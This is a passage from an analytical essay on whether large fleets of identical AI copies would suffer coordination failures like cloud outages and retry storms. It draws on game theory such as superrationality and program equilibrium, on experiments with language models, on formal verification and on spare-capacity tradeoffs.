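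The argument that AI copies would also fail in this way starts from the claim that fleets fail because of how their parts interact, even when no part is stupid or malicious. But the parts were very simple programs, which is a good reason not to assume that AI copies would repeat their mistakes. Still, intelligent people wrote those programs, and they have not always removed dangers they knew about. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, call metastable failures one of the most important causes of downtime in the cloud. They add that people still widely recommend retrying a fixed number of times after a timeout, despite the known problems with doing so.

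The argument also assumes that copies would interact on a large scale, but an operator can divide them into separate cells. Among 1,000 copies, 499,500 pairs could interfere with each other, while ten cells of 100 contain only 49,500 pairs. Copies that never exchange messages may still share networks and databases, however, and they depend on the servers that run the model. When OpenAI's clusters failed in December 2024, all its services went down, regardless of what its models were working on.

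Finally, the argument depends on identical copies making the same mistakes at the same times. When Ballestero and colleagues offered no reward for matching or differing, two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. They also cite research showing that language models tend to make the same errors. There is less evidence that copies act at the same time, and most of it comes from experiments that started them together.

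Operators can reduce this similarity by mixing models or giving copies different information, and the similarity may do only modest damage. Ballestero and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two firms use AI agents to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one agent reads résumés and the other reads letters, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if both agents read the same documents.

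AI copies would probably have some trouble coordinating, but that doesn't mean they would have more trouble than people do, or that they couldn't foresee most of it.

### What copies have in their favor

People who write about large populations of digital minds often expect them to cooperate unusually well. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems, which are software versions of human brains that reproduce as exact copies, usually whole teams at a time. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies made from one saved emulation would start with the same motives, and that frequently replacing them with fresh copies would keep those motives from drifting apart. Such copies could work for a common good without laws to bind them, and could staff a uniform army or bureaucracy.

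Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies similar reasoning to companies. Employees would all share the firm's goals. Copies of one chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, and they could exchange the model's internal representations instead of words, with almost no miscommunication. Patel gives this scenario a 25% chance of being roughly right.

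Shared motives would remove rivalry, but many of the outages had other causes. Amazon's three DNS enactors had no conflicting goals, yet together they deleted a record that all of DynamoDB's customers needed. Perfect communication would not remove queues. If 30,000 copies each send a central copy one report an hour, and it needs one second to absorb each report, more than eight hours of work arrive every hour. Patel would give the central copy more computing power, but if that means running nine central copies in parallel, those nine have to coordinate with one another.

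Speed has a similar drawback. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists hardware advantages of digital minds, including components that could communicate about two million times faster than neurons. This would let copies agree on a plan sooner, but it could also spread a failure faster. In 2025, for example, Google's databases copied a faulty policy around the world within seconds.

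Preparation is a more promising advantage, because an operator can number the copies when they start and give them rules for dividing the work. The rules don't have to fix every role in advance. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which AI agents coordinate through market-like rules and gradually develop specialized roles.

Numbered copies can also agree on a seed, a starting number from which each generates the same random-looking sequence. When 412 comes up in the sequence, copy 412 takes the next free slot without having to message the others. If copy 412 has crashed, the slot goes unused until another copy's number comes up. Simple rules like this would prevent many thundering herds. In situations nobody prepared for, the copies would have to rely on predicting one another.

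### Cooperating with a copy of oneself

The standard test of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

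Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. They will make the same choice, so each will get $3 if they cooperate or $1 if they defect. Hofstadter called this superrationality. In 1983 he tested it on twenty friends, each of whom made one choice that applied to their games with all nineteen others. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each.

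It is disputed whether the defectors were wrong. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explains that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted your choice and acted on the prediction. Philosophers have argued at length about whether a rational player should cooperate even with an exact copy.

Programmers can avoid the dispute if their programs can read each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get $3, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

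*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if the other program's code had even an extra comment. If an operator had updated half of a fleet that used this program, about half of all pairs would refuse to cooperate. AI copies are seldom identical in this strict sense anyway, because they have different instructions and histories.

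*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without matching code, because each looks for a proof of how the other will behave. Proving how a large language model will behave is much harder than proving how a short program will.

A program can also simulate the other one to see what it does. If the other program simulates it in turn, the simulations could go on forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that avoids this by having a small probability *ε* of cooperating without simulating anything. If both players use this program and *ε* is 5%, the chain of simulations is 20 programs long on average.

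With three players, each program may have to simulate two others. At the same *ε*, every simulation starts an average of 1.9 more, which makes about 613 at the tenth level. The paper calls this a "hydra of simulations". For *n* players, the number dies out reliably only if

(*n* − 1)(1 − *ε*) < 1

so each of 1,000 copies would have to skip the simulation more than 99.9% of the time. The paper develops better methods for larger groups, but it also proves that simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's approach can unless the programs share a source of randomness. Superrational copies have a shortcut. They only need to ask which choice would be best if all of them made it.

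They don't have to be perfectly alike for this to work. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) values a possible choice *y*, when similar players usually choose *x*, at

(1 − *b*) × *u*(*y*, *x*) + *b* × *u*(*y*, *y*)

where *u* is the payoff and *b* is the weight the player gives to the possibility that the other will make the same change. If players usually cooperate, defecting is worth 5(1 − *b*) + *b* dollars and cooperating is worth 3. Always defecting is therefore worse than cooperating once *b* exceeds one-half.

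Some language models already behave partly in this way. Sinishaw and colleagues told each model to maximize its own reward and told it that its counterpart was running the same model. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other kinds of game, on a scale where mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of game.

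### When copies have to choose differently

The same formula shows why this kind of reasoning can't replace labels. Suppose two copies each get a point only if they choose different sides, and each chooses side A with probability *y*. The chance that they differ is 2*y*(1 − *y*), which is at most one-half. Greater similarity can raise each player's earnings from $1 to $3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but no value of *b* helps here as long as both copies use the same *y*.

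Hofstadter illustrates the difficulty with two friends, you and Jane, who have the same taste in music. Two concerts are on the same evening. You prefer the first but would like Jane to go to the second and tell you about it. The more alike your tastes are, the more you would trust her report, and the less likely she is to go.

Hofstadter imagined a billion-dollar prize that one of twenty people can win, but only if exactly one of them asks for it. If they can't communicate, their best option is the random method described earlier for claiming a single slot, in which each person rolls a twenty-sided die to decide whether to ask. The method works only if the losers accept their rolls, because if they reconsider, they will all find the same reason to ask anyway.

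Language models often identify what such a situation requires and still fail. When Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models could avoid matching a counterpart's answer, most of the reasoning they examined was about choosing something obscure. That approach is sensible, but copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can arrive at the same one. Telling a model that its counterpart was an exact copy reduced the rate of matching answers by only two percentage points. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

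Coordination seems harder in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues tested 11 smaller models in games between teams of two or three copies. When each copy had three actions to choose from, most models scored below the benchmark in nearly every kind of game. The researchers left out the two strongest models because of the cost, so these results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

Foresight is therefore most valuable before a job begins, when copies can still agree on which number each will have, because a copy that realizes during an outage that it needs a number may have no way to get one.

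### Doubt in a large fleet

Even when all the copies should do the same thing, a little doubt can stop them from doing it. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes their button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing.

Pushing may look safer to each player, even though it seems obvious that nobody should push. A player may suspect that someone else will waver, then realize that the others suspect the same. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and notes that brighter players see the danger sooner, so a group of slow thinkers might do better.

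If a player thinks each of the other *n* − 1 players will push with probability *d*, the chance that none of them will is (1 − *d*)^(*n* − 1). A player who wants money should hold back only if this chance is above one in ten. A player who cares about the group's total should hold back if it is above one in 10*n*, since pushing adds $100 to the total and success is worth $1,000*n*.

| What each player wants | Highest tolerable *d*, 20 players | Highest tolerable *d*, 1,000 players |
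|---|---|---|
| The most money for itself | 11% | 0.23% |
| The most money for the group | 24% | 0.92% |

A shared goal makes coordination more reliable, but in a large fleet, even slight doubt about the other copies can make it fail. AI copies would have less reason than people to suspect one another of foolishness, but they might reasonably suspect that a few of the 1,000 had crashed, were running an old version or had different instructions. A better remedy is to avoid plans that a single copy can ruin. For example, a server with spare capacity can recover even if some clients keep retrying.

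### What proofs and simulations leave out

Copies could check their rules before using them. Agents that can write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could presumably verify a rule for sharing a lock, and many people expect AI to make such checks routine. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that Amazon's engineers have used formal methods to find design errors since 2011.

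Such proofs work very well for the parts of a system they cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search of more than eight months that found no errors in the protocols of three systems with machine-checked proofs. The search found 16 bugs elsewhere, including 11 in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three of those 11 affected recovery after a crash, and three others could crash a server when another server had fallen behind. Amazon's 2025 outage also began when one enactor fell behind the others.

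Researchers found the same pattern in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that CompCert has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and that none of the problems found were in the verified parts. More proofs can shrink the unproved part but not remove it. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems, notes that some assumptions about a system's surroundings will always remain. If copies of one model write both the code and the description of its surroundings, they may leave the same thing out of both.

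Metastable failures are a further problem for proofs, which usually establish that something bad never happens or that something good eventually does. A server that handles each request correctly and eventually recovers can meet both conditions and still be useless for months. In their 2014 paper on formal methods, Amazon's engineers wrote that they knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict prolonged slowdowns. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon increasingly uses simulations for this, but describe the tools as still at an early stage.

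AI copies would also be harder to simulate than simple clients. Simulating 1,000 copies exactly takes about as much compute as running them. A copy can make a rough forecast with much less compute by sampling its own choice 100 times. This would usually estimate the share of the fleet that will make a given choice to within ten percentage points. People can't do this nearly as well, although one of Hofstadter's friends tried by observing how often he felt inclined to cooperate. But if every copy makes the same forecast and responds to it in the same way, their response makes the forecast wrong, as in the El Farol bar problem.

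### Reasoning while the system is failing

During an outage, a copy may see only its own timeouts. Suppose that when all of a copy's requests time out, the cause is a broken server ten times as often as an overload of the whole fleet. The copy should then infer a 91% chance of a broken server and move to another one. If the cause is actually an overload, all 1,000 copies will make the same decision without any error in reasoning, move together and overload the next server too.

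A more farsighted copy would consider what would happen if every copy followed the same rule. It might move with a probability of 5% every few seconds. If the server is broken, this delays the move. If the problem is an overload, about 50 copies move first, and the others may be able to see whether the next server can cope. This is an advantage over a simple program, but only if the copies have considered the possibility of an overload and can still get information. Amazon's engineers lost their monitoring almost immediately in 2021, and copies that run on the failing machines may not be able to think at all.

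Better foresight could also lead operators to keep less spare capacity. Brooker and Desai say that formal checks let cautious engineers design more boldly without adding risk. In one case, Amazon's engineers shortened a database step from two network round trips to one and a half. The claim about risk is probably true of the properties the engineers checked, but operators could become bolder about spare capacity too. If they trusted AI copies to prevent overloads, they might run a fleet at 90% of its capacity instead of 60%. They would need a third fewer servers, but the fleet could then survive the loss of only 10% of them instead of 40%. Ordinary failures would become rarer, but any that the copies did not foresee would be worse.

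### How large the constraint is

A 15-hour outage takes up 0.17% of a year. For a person who works 2,000 hours a year, the same share is less than three and a half hours. Permanent precautions, such as the 50% extra hardware in Google's example of spare capacity, take up a much larger share of resources. A workforce of AI copies could absorb both and still do an enormous amount of work.

The yearly average matters less if failures come at the worst times. Microsoft's gateway collapsed during the daily peak in North America, and recovery caused most of Amazon's 2025 outage. Failures have at most a tendency to come at such times, since AT&T's network failed on a public holiday and DynamoDB's record disappeared shortly before midnight.

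Suppose a fleet has one major outage a year. If the outage is equally likely to start at any time, the chance that it starts within a given 24 hours is about 0.27%. If half of such outages start during the busiest 5% of hours, the chance rises to about 2.7% for any 24 of those busy hours.

A contest, such as a war fought by the uniform army that Shulman imagines, would strain a fleet more than any ordinary busy day. Load might exceed anything the copies had tested, their orders would change quickly, and they would have to recover from repeated losses of machines. The chance of an outage could be far above 2.7%, and a 15-hour outage would last about a fifth of a three-day contest. But the opponent would face friction too, and an outage would decide the contest only if the opponent could still take advantage of it. That is doubtful if both sides rely on the same cloud services.

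Perrow's theory of normal accidents implies that these failures are a lasting limit on what AI copies can do, because greater intelligence doesn't make the parts less complex or less tightly coupled. But operators partly choose how tightly to couple a fleet, and can loosen the coupling with cells, short queues and spare capacity. Patel would probably see the failures as an engineering cost, and many cloud engineers might agree, since they already pay for such measures. Cook's account of complex systems fits better with seeing the failures as occasional setbacks, because defenses stop most of them but an unforeseen combination sometimes gets through.

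In everyday work, coordination failures are best described as extra engineering work with occasional setbacks. Copies that prepare well could probably avoid most of the simple herds and retry storms, and better models should avoid more of them. The remaining failures would come mainly from shared blind spots and untested conditions. One of these could decide a short contest, but an opponent could not count on it happening in time.
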